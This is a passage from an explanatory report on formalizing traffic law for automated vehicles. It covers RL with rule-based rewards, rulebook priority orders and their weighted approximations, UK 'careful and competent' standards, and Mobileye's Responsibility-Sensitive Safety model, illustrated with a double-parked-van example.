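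Their remedy uses robustness as a training reward. A neural network, called the critic, learns to estimate from any given situation how well the car will comply with the rules in future. A conventional planner generates candidate trajectories and includes the critic's estimate in its cost function, so it can account for violations beyond its planning horizon. The training covered three German highway rules: keeping a safe distance, not driving faster than traffic to the left, and staying in the right-hand lane at a no-overtaking sign. In tests on recorded highway traffic, the system predicted and prevented violations beyond the planning horizon.

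The car could detect signs up to 100 metres away. At 108 km/h it covers that distance in 3.3 seconds, so the extra warning is useful but short. The third rule also differs slightly from the law. The sign prohibits overtaking, but the formula requires the car to be in the right-hand lane, which is easier to check, so a car in the left lane breaks the formula even if it is passing nobody.

### Training on the Highway Code

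Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, used rules from Britain's Highway Code to train a model that turns a camera image and the state of the car into throttle and steering commands. They wrote three checks in first-order logic, which has no built-in time operators:

- Speed: the car must not exceed the lowest of four speeds, set for the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility.
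- Following distance: the gap must be at least a base stopping distance multiplied by the largest of several factors, such as those for a poor road surface and poor visibility.
- Priority: the car must start to slow down when it has to give way, for example to a pedestrian at a zebra crossing.

These checks are the researchers' interpretation of the Code. For instance, they use only the largest factor, so a wet road in fog requires no more distance than the worse of the two conditions alone.

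The model first learned to imitate a rule-based driver in the CARLA simulator, from about 20,000 images. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it proposed four actions for each image. A simple motion model projected where each action would take the car, and the checks graded the result. The reward was

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} s_r + 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n} - \lVert a - a^{*}\rVert^2$$

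where $n$ is the number of checks that apply, $s_r$ is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, $n_{\text{pass}}$ is the number of passes, $a$ is the proposed action and $a^{*}$ is what the rule-based driver did. All three checks have equal weight, so failing to slow for a pedestrian loses as much as following too closely.

On about 3,600 test images, the overall pass rate rose from 92.9 per cent after imitation to 97.6 per cent with the best reinforcement learning method. The biggest change was in giving way. Despite its high overall pass rate, the model trained only by imitation never slowed down when it had to give way, so it failed the priority check every time the check applied. Reinforcement learning with the best method eliminated these failures. On icy roads, compliance with the speed check rose from 43.6 to 100 per cent. Compliance had been low after imitation because the model copied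 the rule-based driver, which often drove too fast on ice.

Following distance improved much less. The best model still failed that check in roughly 6 to 10 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers counted. They suggest that keeping the right distance is harder to learn because the required gap keeps changing with the traffic.

In these tests, the model predicted short sequences of actions from recorded images. It did not drive a real or simulated car, so its mistakes could not lead it into new situations. The same checks supplied both the reward and the test score, so the results show that the model learned to pass those checks, but not that it drives more safely.

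The reward also had no term for completing the trip, smoothness or comfort, apart from the penalty for departing from the rule-based driver's actions. When driving straight, the best model braked in 38.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent for the two other reinforcement learning methods, and accelerated in 4 per cent, compared with about 10. Some of the extra braking may be sensible caution, but all three checks favour slowing down, and none would flag a car that dawdled along an empty road. The German highway rule against impeding traffic would flag it.

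### Thresholds, perception and exceptions

Researchers chose many of the numbers in these formulas rather than taking them from the law. German law requires drivers to stop at a stop sign, but the researchers chose the three seconds. In the highway rules, they similarly defined "congestion" as at least three vehicles ahead in the lane travelling at no more than 10 km/h, and a "slightly higher speed" as a difference of less than 20 km/h.

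Such choices can matter as much as the rule itself. The safe-distance rule assumes that the ego vehicle reacts in 0.3 seconds, so if both cars are travelling at 108 km/h, the required gap is only about 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it would be 32 metres. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is imprecise because courts have to judge cases with little evidence, whereas automated cars record enough data to apply exact rules. That is a good reason to write the numbers down, but it leaves open who should choose them.

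**Predicates need accurate perception.** The intersection rules assume that the ego vehicle has an unobstructed view, and a true-or-false predicate has no value for "the car cannot see". The rules also leave out pedestrians, cyclists and police signals. In the Highway Code experiment, a second AI model supplied the facts about the scene in each image. If it overlooked a pedestrian, the priority check did not apply, and the driving model incurred no penalty for continuing at full speed. The test relied on the same facts, so it would have missed the error too.

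Engineers can partly solve this with a rule about visibility. The German speed rule requires a car to be able to stop within the distance it can see. Suppose the nearest place where a child could step out from behind the double-parked van is 5 metres ahead. With the half-second reaction time and 6 m/s² braking assumed earlier, the car could drive at up to 19 km/h. But as the car approaches the end of the van, that distance shrinks and the permitted speed falls towards zero, so a strict version of the rule would again leave the car stuck.

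Exceptions cause a different difficulty. A first attempt at a rule for passing the van might be:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{crosses solid line} \Rightarrow \mathbf{H}_{[0,20]}(\text{vehicle ahead stationary}) \land \text{opposite lane clear}\big)$$

$\mathbf{H}_{[0,20]}$ means "throughout the last 20 seconds". The formula lets the car pass the parked van, but it also lets the car pass a van that has been waiting at a red light for 20 seconds. Adding the condition "no red light ahead" rules out that case, but the car could still pass a van that is waiting for a funeral procession to cross. The formula also forbids the car to go if a police officer waves it across after five seconds. Fixing each case requires another predicate, and the car must correctly perceive whether that predicate holds.

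*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) handles exceptions to traffic rules by first detecting possible violations and then checking whether they are excused. It encodes Highway Code rules for junctions in a restricted form of English that a computer can execute. In the simulation, a monitor flags a potential violation whenever a vehicle moves through a red light. A second program, the validator, then checks for a lawful excuse, which it finds for an ambulance but not for an ordinary car.

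This arrangement suits enforcement, where someone can gather more facts after the event, but a planner has to decide beforehand whether an excuse applies. The validator also recognises only the excuses its programmers listed. Sartor and colleagues note that the Code uses "MUST" for legal duties but "should" or "take extra care" for much of its other advice. They add that people know how to interpret such phrases, while a computer may need additional rules.

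Coverage is also limited. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules in the literature. Researchers have added many rules since, but individual collections can still be incomplete. The intersection set omits pedestrians and cyclists, and the Highway Code experiment included only three checks.

### "Careful and competent" driving

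Some legal standards are deliberately open-ended. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which will guide decisions on which self-driving vehicles may use public roads. The government must frame the principles with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads in Great Britain will be safer with these vehicles than without them. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the careful and competent standard is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

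The principles are not yet final. The government published a draft in June 2026. It contained ten principles, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. On 27 November, Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, still described the principles as a draft. The full regulatory framework is expected in late 2027, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026).

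The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) acknowledges that an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. People mostly described behaviour, which the department sorted into five themes: vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Some respondents considered the standard too low, but industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a measurable higher one. The department kept the standard, partly because a draft United Nations regulation also uses it. It argued that the standard is above the level of an average driver, since the average includes drunk or distracted drivers.

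Formal logic fits some of these themes better than others. An engineer can write formulas for stopping at a red light or avoiding harsh braking. Anticipating hazards is harder to formalize because it depends on clues, such as a ball rolling into the road that a child may be chasing. A formula could cover the ball, but not every such clue. A formula about a single drive also cannot express the aim of making the country's roads safer, which depends on how many automated cars there are and what kind of driving they replace.

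To be authorised under the Act, a vehicle must be capable of travelling both safely and legally. Passing every formal traffic rule would be good evidence that it can travel legally, if the thresholds and perception were sound, but only partial evidence that it can travel safely. A car could obey every rule at the van and still pull out so abruptly that the oncoming driver brakes in alarm.

For the rest, regulators are turning to methods they use to assess human drivers. British authorities have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, initially to assess applications for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems. The authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

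## Ranking the rules: rulebooks and priority orders

When no trajectory satisfies every traffic formula, as when the car is stuck behind the double-parked van, the formulas alone don't determine which rule the car should break. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed ranking the rules, and called a ranked set a rulebook, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the parts maker Aptiv, and used the method on its cars.

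### How a rulebook ranks outcomes

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number. Zero means the outcome complies, and larger numbers mean worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene, not only the self-driving car.

A rule's violation score must still distinguish better from worse behavior after the car has broken the rule. If a speed rule gives 0 for staying under the limit and 1 for exceeding it, a car that has already exceeded the limit can't improve its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit instead, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car still brakes when it can no longer avoid a collision.

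For the same reason, rulebooks do not treat any outcome as infeasible. A planner with hard constraints rejects every trajectory that breaks one, so if every available trajectory does, it has none left to choose from. A moving car will still end up somewhere, and it should take the least catastrophic option.

A priority order can rank two rules equally or leave them unranked relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example in which avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly, staying on the drivable area may rank equally with respecting lane direction, and the safety of property and that of animals may have no ranking between them.

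The order on rules then produces an order on outcomes. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if every rule that $x$ breaks more badly is outweighed by a more important rule that $y$ breaks more badly:

$$x \preceq y \quad\text{if, for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

When the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and uses the next rule only if they tie. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way.

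### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues give an example with an obstacle in the road, four trajectories and four rules. In the table, 1 means a violation.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stops at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: squeezes past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longer |
| c: crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longer still |
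| d: crosses it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Blockage ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them, and neither outranks the other. Trajectory a is the worst because it alone breaks the top rule. Trajectory c is better than d because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal. Trajectory b can't be ranked against c or d, because it does better on lane keeping but worse on clearance, and no higher rule separates them.

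Adding a priority between lane keeping and clearance determines the full order. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a. The engineers tested both versions on the planner of their test car, a Renault Zoe. It planned to stay in its lane and pass close to a stationary vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher, and to cross the lane boundary and leave more room when clearance did.

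Censi and colleagues regard the missing comparison as a strength, since a specification can leave open whatever its writers don't care about. To fill in the rest later, they allow three operations:

- Priority refinement adds a ranking between rules that had none.
- Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding them with positive weights.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

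They prove that if the original rulebook ranks one outcome strictly above another, the rulebook produced by any of these operations does too. Inserting a rule anywhere but at the bottom could reverse that ranking, because the new rule could overrule every rule beneath it.

Aggregating rules of equal rank reintroduces weights, but only within that rank. In another test, the car had to change lanes before a turn. The engineers gave equal rank to a rule against changing lanes close to the intersection and a rule against sharp steering. They added the two violations together, and the car's path depended on the weight they gave to steering.

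### Ranking the plans for the double-parked van

We can use the earlier figures for the van to compare four plans, assuming the oncoming car does not brake. The stopping shortfall is how far past the 5-metre mark the self-driving car would travel before stopping if a child stepped out 5 metres ahead.

| Plan | Collision | Stopping shortfall | Blockage | Time over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the van leaves | 0 | 0 m | 1 | 0 s |
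| Pass now at 10 km/h | 1 | 0 m | 0 | 5.4 s |
| Pass now at 30 km/h | 0 | 5 m | 0 | 1.8 s |
| Let the oncoming car by, then pass at 10 km/h | 0 | 0 m | 0 | 5.4 s |

With the rules ranked from left to right, the best plan is to let the oncoming car by and then pass the van slowly, as most drivers would. If time over the line ranks above blockage instead, the car waits for the van's driver to come back. If neither rule ranks above the other, someone still has to choose between the two plans.

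A weighted reward could select the same plan, but an engineer would first have to decide how many seconds over the line are as bad as one metre of shortfall. The ranking doesn't require this number, and changing the units doesn't affect it.

The drawback of a strict ranking is that no saving in time, however large, can justify even the smallest increase in a higher-ranked violation. People do not drive that way, and governments that put a finite price on a small reduction in the risk of death do not make policy that way. Strict ranking suits comparisons such as collisions against turn signals, where a realistic trade would almost never favour the lower rule, but it is much less suited to weighing clearance against progress.

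### Why large weights are not quite a ranking

A weighted sum can differ from a strict ranking even when the top weight is enormous. Suppose a metre of lost clearance subtracts 1,000 points and a second of delay subtracts one. Half a millimetre of extra clearance is then worth half a point, so avoiding a second of delay outweighs it, whereas a strict ranking would put clearance first. If the weight is raised to a million, the same problem occurs at smaller distances.

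In general, no reward formula can reproduce a priority ranking, a result that Halder and colleagues take from the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose that the clearance violation $x$ and the delay $y$ can each be any real number from 0 to 1, that clearance ranks first, and that some reward $R(x, y)$ reproduces the ranking.

1. For each $x$, no delay must earn more than full delay, so there is a gap between $R(x, 1)$ and $R(x, 0)$.
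2. Gaps for different values of $x$ cannot overlap, because every outcome with a smaller $x$ must earn more than every outcome with a larger one.
3. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every value of $x$ would have a fraction of its own.
4. That is impossible, because the real numbers between 0 and 1 outnumber the fractions.

Weights can reproduce a ranking exactly when each violation has only a limited number of levels. Halder and colleagues show this with the broken-down vehicle mentioned earlier. They rank collisions above progress and progress above lane keeping, with levels of 0 or 1 for collisions, 0 to 6 for lack of progress and 0 to 3 for leaving the lane. The score, which the planner minimises, is

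$$s = 32\,c_{\text{collision}} + 4\,c_{\text{progress}} + c_{\text{lane}}$$

Each level of lost progress adds 4 to a plan's penalty score, more than the worst lane violation, and a collision adds 32, more than the worst of everything else combined (27). Overtaking and returning to the lane has levels (0, 1, 1) and scores 5. Overtaking without returning scores 6 or 7, depending on the trajectory. A plan that never leaves the lane but makes little progress has levels (0, 5, 0) and scores 20, and one that ends in a collision scores 48.

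These weights grow quickly. The full planner has 12 rules, two that are pass or fail and ten with 32 levels each, so the top weight is $2^{51}$, or about two million billion. Abouelazm and colleagues also base the reward in *Balancing Progress and Safety* on a hierarchy, but they give each level a quarter of the weight of the one above. A large gain in comfort can therefore outweigh a small loss of progress, which may be sensible but is not a strict ranking.

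### Rulebook control in real time

In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, settle for an approximation that a car could compute quickly. Their controller sorts nine families of rules into four tiers, squares each tier's violation and multiplies it by a weight: $10^8$ for safety, $10^5$ for traffic regulations, $10^2$ for comfort and 1 for efficiency.

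They describe this as a bias towards the higher tiers, with no lexicographic guarantee. Squaring makes the penalty for small violations especially low. Going 3 centimetres past the road-edge limit adds about the same penalty as driving 1 metre per second over the speed limit, because $10^8 \times 0.03^2$ is close to $10^5$.

The controller plans ten times a second. In 150 simulated scenes based on recorded traffic, a plan typically took 28 milliseconds to compute on a workstation. The slowest took 5.74 seconds, but a limit on processor time cut the maximum to 104 milliseconds. The limit stopped about 12 per cent of calculations, and in those cases the car used the best plan found so far.

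Average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was 93.6 per cent for the controller, 93.7 per cent for a replay of the human drivers, and about 91.5 to 91.8 per cent for two other planners. When every tier had a weight of $10^4$, the controller's deficit relative to the human drivers grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. With $10^8$ on every tier, it was 1.03 points, so the benefit seems to come from the differences between the weights and not from their size. The evidence is modest because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.04-point deficit runs from a deficit of 1.07 points to an advantage of 0.52.

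The average also hides the kind of trade that ranking is supposed to prevent. Compliance with two top-tier rules fell, from 99.98 to 97.12 per cent for the rule against driving on non-traversable surfaces and from 100 to 97.94 per cent for the drivable-surface rule. A gain of 2.6 points in headway, a bottom-tier rule, helped to cancel these losses in the average. The losses were concentrated in the scenes where the car strayed furthest from the human driver's path.

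Hajieghrary and colleagues also record which rules the controller relaxed at each step and by how much. After an incident, an engineer could use this log to find out which rule was relaxed, but could not learn this from a single reward total.

### When a tiny gain outweighs the whole trip

The main objection to strict priority is that a trivial difference on a high-ranked rule overrides all the lower ones. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm and colleagues warn that a car might prefer a negligible gain in clearance to significant progress, and so never move.

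This can easily happen with the van. In the table above, slow passing has a stopping shortfall of zero, but only while the hidden spot is still 5 metres ahead. When the spot is half a metre ahead, a car moving at 5 km/h needs about 0.86 metres to stop, so its shortfall is 0.36 metres. Waiting has no shortfall, so the strict ranking favours it even if the van stays all day.

Uncertainty makes the objection stronger. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes that classical rulebooks generalise both temporal-logic planning and optimisation-based control in the deterministic setting, where each action has one known outcome. On a real street, each action has many possible outcomes. If the top rule is to minimise the probability of a collision, and passing the van raises that probability by one in a billion, strict priority again leaves the car parked.

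**Thresholds** are the simplest reply. Halder and colleagues group violations into bands by size and ignore differences within a band. In their example, two outcomes have violations of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), with the top rule listed first. Under a strict ranking, the first outcome wins because its violation of the top rule is 0.001 smaller, even though its violation of the lower rule is far larger. If 3.005 and 3.006 are in the same band, the second wins. Likewise, if shortfalls of up to half a metre count as zero, the car can creep past the van.

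However, shortfalls of 0.01 and 0.49 metres now fall in the same band and count as equal, while 0.49 and 0.51 do not, and the car has no incentive to stay well inside the band. Finer bands reduce these problems but bring back the original sensitivity. In 10,000 simple test problems, Halder and colleagues found that finer bands gave results closer to those of the strict ranking, which is an improvement only where the strict ranking was right.

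Bands also make planning faster because the planner can minimise a single score. The usual alternative is to optimise the top rule, hold its result fixed, optimise the next, and so on. In 1,750 simulated traffic scenes, this took 4.9 seconds on average and found no usable trajectory in 51.3 per cent of scenes. Minimising the single score took 0.38 seconds and gave almost identical results in the scenes that both methods solved. But 0.38 seconds is still nearly twice the test car's replanning interval of 0.2 seconds. Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve any plan that deliberately breaks a rule.

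### Tolerances and return distributions

Abouelazm and colleagues use a tolerance instead of fixed bands, so two actions tie on an objective if they differ by less than a set amount. Tolerances have no fixed edges, but they can make the ranking circular. Suppose actions A, B and C have clearance scores of 1.0, 0.85 and 0.7, each makes more progress than the one before, and the tolerance is 0.2. B ties with A on clearance and beats it on progress, C beats B in the same way, and A beats C on clearance.

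Their algorithm avoids cycles by working down the hierarchy and discarding actions at each level. It drops C because of its clearance, then chooses B over A. But if A had not been available, the algorithm would have kept C and chosen it, so the car's choice can depend on an action it rejects.

The system learns through reinforcement learning in CARLA. For each objective, a separate part of the network estimates the whole distribution of possible returns, not just the average. This is meant to avoid treating noise in one estimate as a real difference. To compare actions, the algorithm puts the returns on a common scale and builds an ideal distribution by taking the best return at each quantile. It then measures each action's average distance from that ideal.

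The published formula uses less of the distribution than this suggests. No action can exceed the ideal at any quantile, so an action's distance from the ideal is the ideal's average return minus the action's average return. The ideal is the same for any two actions being compared, so the difference between their distances depends only on their average returns. For example, suppose one action has returns of 0, 0, 0 and −4 at four quantiles, and another has −1 at all four. The ideal is 0, 0, 0 and −1, and both actions are 0.75 away from it. The formula treats them as equal, although the first can have a much worse return.

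The ranking itself did seem to help. Abouelazm and colleagues ranked safety first, then risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, and tested the cars at intersections without traffic lights. The table compares their best version with a standard network they trained on a weighted sum of the same objectives. Density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Success, weighted | Success, ranked | Collisions, weighted | Collisions, ranked |
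|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.7% | 81.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 67.9% | 47.2% | 31.4% |
| 1.0 | 43.4% | 63.7% | 53.8% | 35.3% |

Separate estimates for each objective did not produce this improvement on their own. When the researchers kept the estimates separate but chose actions by averaging them, the car succeeded on only 39.1 per cent of drives in the densest traffic. When they left risk and lane keeping unranked relative to each other, it succeeded on 64.2 per cent, about the same as with the full ranking.

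The ranked system's car rarely got stuck, as less than 1 per cent of its drives ended in anything other than success, a collision or leaving the road. The system's tolerance was 0.2 on the common scale. Doubling it to 0.4 cut success in the densest traffic to 45.5 per cent, barely better than the weighted sum. The researchers did not test a tolerance of zero, so the experiment does not show how strict the ranking can be before the car gets stuck. Even the best version crashed on more than a third of drives in dense traffic. Because lane keeping ranks above progress, the same order would keep a car behind the van unless the difference in lane keeping fell within the tolerance.

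### Who should set the order

One of nuTonomy's experiments shows how much can depend on a single priority. The engineers presented the planner with two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, and the engineers limited its braking so that it could not avoid a collision.

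When all collisions counted equally, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. The engineers then ranked avoiding collisions in which the car would be at fault above avoiding those that others cause. With this ranking, the planner stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle travelling the wrong way. Censi and colleagues think this priority captures the concept of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a safety model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye.

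There is a good case for the second choice, since the driver in the opposite lane was obeying the law and the swerve would have shifted the harm onto that person. But the ranking also protects the manufacturer from liability, and taken alone it would make the ego vehicle hit a pedestrian who had stepped out unlawfully rather than dent a parked car through its own fault. Ranking a rule about injury above both collision rules would prevent that, but it could also bring back the swerve if the lower speed meant less harm, so someone has to decide whether fault or injury comes first.

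Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make this choice. They want national and global regulations to set the safety and liability priorities after an informed public debate, and manufacturers to set the rest. Their theorem supports this division, because a manufacturer that uses only the three permitted operations cannot reverse a preference the regulator has set.

The debate can be about groups of rules instead of individual ones. NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, and the researchers estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Sorting 200 rules into a dozen groups reduces the number of pairs to compare from 19,900 to 66. The researchers put human safety at the top and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion.

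One order may not suit every vehicle or situation. *ScenicRules* gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above the rules of the road. It offers its own group orderings only as a baseline.

A regulator would also have to control how manufacturers measure violations. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the minimum clearance from local driving data, so that cars adapt to local driving culture. Ranking clearance above lane keeping would achieve little if the required clearance were only ten centimetres, whether it was learned from data or chosen by the manufacturer.

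## Safety envelopes: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and its assumptions

Engineers can use physics to decide how much clearance a car needs, by calculating how much room it takes to stop when another driver does something sudden but plausible. This calculation defines a safety envelope, the set of situations from which the car can still avoid causing a collision, given stated assumptions about other road users. The best-known envelope is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye published in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

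### Why the guarantee is about causing crashes

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety starts from the fact that no car can rule out every collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway is surrounded by other vehicles. If one of them swerves into it, the car may have nowhere to go, however well it drives. It could avoid being surrounded only by staying off busy roads.

The next premise is that test driving cannot prove a car safe enough. The Mobileye researchers put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing for that rate would take a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Even then, the result would not be proof, because a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has about a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without one. The test would also have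 to start again after any change to the planning software. Simulation does not solve the problem, because a simulator can correctly predict the crash rate of one version of the software and still miss a strange manoeuvre that only the next version makes.

This premise depends heavily on the thousandfold target. By the paper's figures, comparing a fleet's safety with that of human drivers takes about 30 million miles. Waymo has now driven more than 200 million, which is enough for that comparison but less than 1 per cent of the 30 billion needed to show that a fleet is a thousand times safer. Minor crashes take fewer miles to measure than fatal ones because they are more common.

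The researchers therefore define what it means to cause a crash and try to build a car that never does. They base the definition on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The definition should agree with human judgements of fault, allow normal driving, and be easy for a computer to check. Mobileye summarises the model in five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, be cautious where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

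### The minimum following distance

Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle takes one second to respond. In the worst case, it accelerates at 3 m/s² during that second and then brakes at only 4 m/s².

1. During the response time, the ego vehicle covers 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres and reaches 23 m/s.
2. Braking from 23 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 23²/8 = 66.1 metres.
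3. The lead car stops within 20²/16 = 25 metres.
4. The gap must cover the difference, 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres.

In general, for a rear car at speed $v_r$ and a front car at speed $v_f$, the minimum distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{acc}}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the response time, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the most the rear car may accelerate while responding, $b_{\min}$ is the least it will brake afterwards, and $b_{\max}$ is the most the front car may brake. The result is sensitive to all four.

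| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 63 m |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² | 41 m |
| Ego vehicle responds in half a second | 43 m |
| Ego vehicle does not accelerate while responding | 45 m |
| Lead car can brake at 10 m/s² | 68 m |

Since the formula assumes the worst plausible braking, the car does not have to predict what the driver ahead intends to do.

### Sideways distance and the required response

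Two cars side by side are not in danger as long as they keep enough lateral distance. RSS calculates this distance in the same way. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until the drift stops. If the response time is one second, the lateral acceleration at most 0.2 m/s² and the lateral braking at least 0.8 m/s², two cars that are driving straight need 25 centimetres between them, plus a small margin. If one is already drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need about a metre.

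A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. The required response then depends on which distance was safe just before. If a car has been closing in from behind in its own lane, it must brake after the response time until it has restored the gap or stopped. If a car has been drifting over from the next lane, it must stop drifting. The lead car must also not brake harder than $b_{\max}$.

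When another driver cuts in too closely, that driver is at fault, but the ego vehicle must still help end the dangerous situation. In Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, it does so by braking moderately. The German safe-distance formula discussed earlier does not require this in the first three seconds after a cut-in.

### Oncoming traffic and right of way

For cars heading towards each other, the minimum distance is the room both cars need to respond and stop. The car in the wrong lane has to brake harder than the car in its own lane.

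This rule has a surprising result for the double-parked van, where the oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h. Assume that both cars accelerate at 3 m/s² during a one-second response time, after which the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and the oncoming car at 4 m/s². RSS forbids the ego vehicle from pulling out at 30 km/h, because the two cars would need 72 metres to stop, but allows it to pull out at 10 km/h, because they would need only 58. At that speed the cars approach each other at 60 km/h, so they use up the two spare metres in about a tenth of a second. Both must then brake to a halt, which leaves the ego vehicle stopped in the wrong lane, facing the other car.

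In the earlier comparison of plans, which assumed that the oncoming car would not brake, the slow pass ended in a collision and the fast one did not. RSS reverses this ranking because it assumes the oncoming driver will brake. It certifies that both cars can stop, but does not assess whether pulling out was considerate or would help the car make progress. The Mobileye researchers intend the envelope for extreme cases and leave ordinary good driving to the planner, so a planner whose only objective was to satisfy RSS could pull out here.

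At junctions, RSS gives one route priority over another. A car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other route. When that car is already there, perhaps stuck after running a red light, the car with priority must brake if it has enough distance. Mobileye acknowledges that this rule can put all the blame on the driver with priority when most people would also blame the one who ran the light. The company accepts this mismatch because it makes its own cars more careful.

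### What the proof establishes

A small decision now could in principle lead to a crash ten minutes later, and no computer can check every possible future. The RSS proof avoids this by induction, which means showing that safety at one moment carries over to the next:

1. The car starts from a standstill or another situation that is not dangerous.
2. While the situation stays that way, the car cannot collide, because both distances have to become unsafe first.
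3. If the situation becomes dangerous, the car performs the required response. It had enough room a moment earlier, so the response works as long as others keep to the assumptions.
4. Either there is no collision, or somebody else failed to respond properly and the ego vehicle is not responsible.

The car can check each nearby road user separately and obey all the resulting limits together, because braking usually satisfies them all. Where routes cross, two required responses can conflict, and the paper adds definitions for these places.

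Part of the conclusion is true by definition. RSS defines a responsible party as one that did not perform the required response, so a car that always performs it can never be responsible. The more substantial results, that a car can always carry out the response and that no collisions occur if everybody does, depend on the assumptions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, treats excluding a reckless cut-in as logically parallel to excluding a comet.

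Fault is also harder to assign than the proof implies. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) notes that sensing delays can lead two cars to identify different start times for a dangerous situation, and the required response depends on that time. The original paper describes a crash that may have no responsible party. A car is following another at a safe distance when the lead car swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary car that the follower then hits. The follower was allowed to assume that the lead car could stop, and the driver who swerved behaved badly but was not in the crash.

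*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the broader criticism that the model consists of equations of motion and its rules are not written in a formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences mechanically or check that they are consistent.

### The child behind the van

RSS assumes that hidden road users behave within reasonable limits, because otherwise a car could never pull out past a building. A car leaving a car park onto a street with a 30 km/h limit might assume that nobody is driving faster than 60 km/h, and edge out slowly enough to be safe if a car is coming at that speed.

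Children are harder to allow for. The Mobileye researchers calculated that a strict guarantee against a child running out would keep a car below 1 m/s, even 5 metres to the side of a row of parked cars. An early version of the paper has a weaker rule. The car is not responsible for hitting the child if it does not accelerate after the child appears, brakes after its response time, and moves more slowly than the child on average between that moment and the impact. A car that passes a hidden spot at a sideways distance $x$ can always meet these conditions if its speed is below

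$$v_{\max}(x) = b\left(-\rho + \sqrt{\rho^2 + \frac{2x}{b}}\right)$$

where $b$ is its braking. With the half-second response and 6 m/s² of braking assumed earlier for the van, the limit is 5.7 km/h at a distance of 1 metre, 9.9 km/h at 2 metres and 13.3 km/h at 3 metres. Under the strict visibility rule, the permitted speed fell to zero as the car approached the end of the van. Here it stays positive, so the car can get past.

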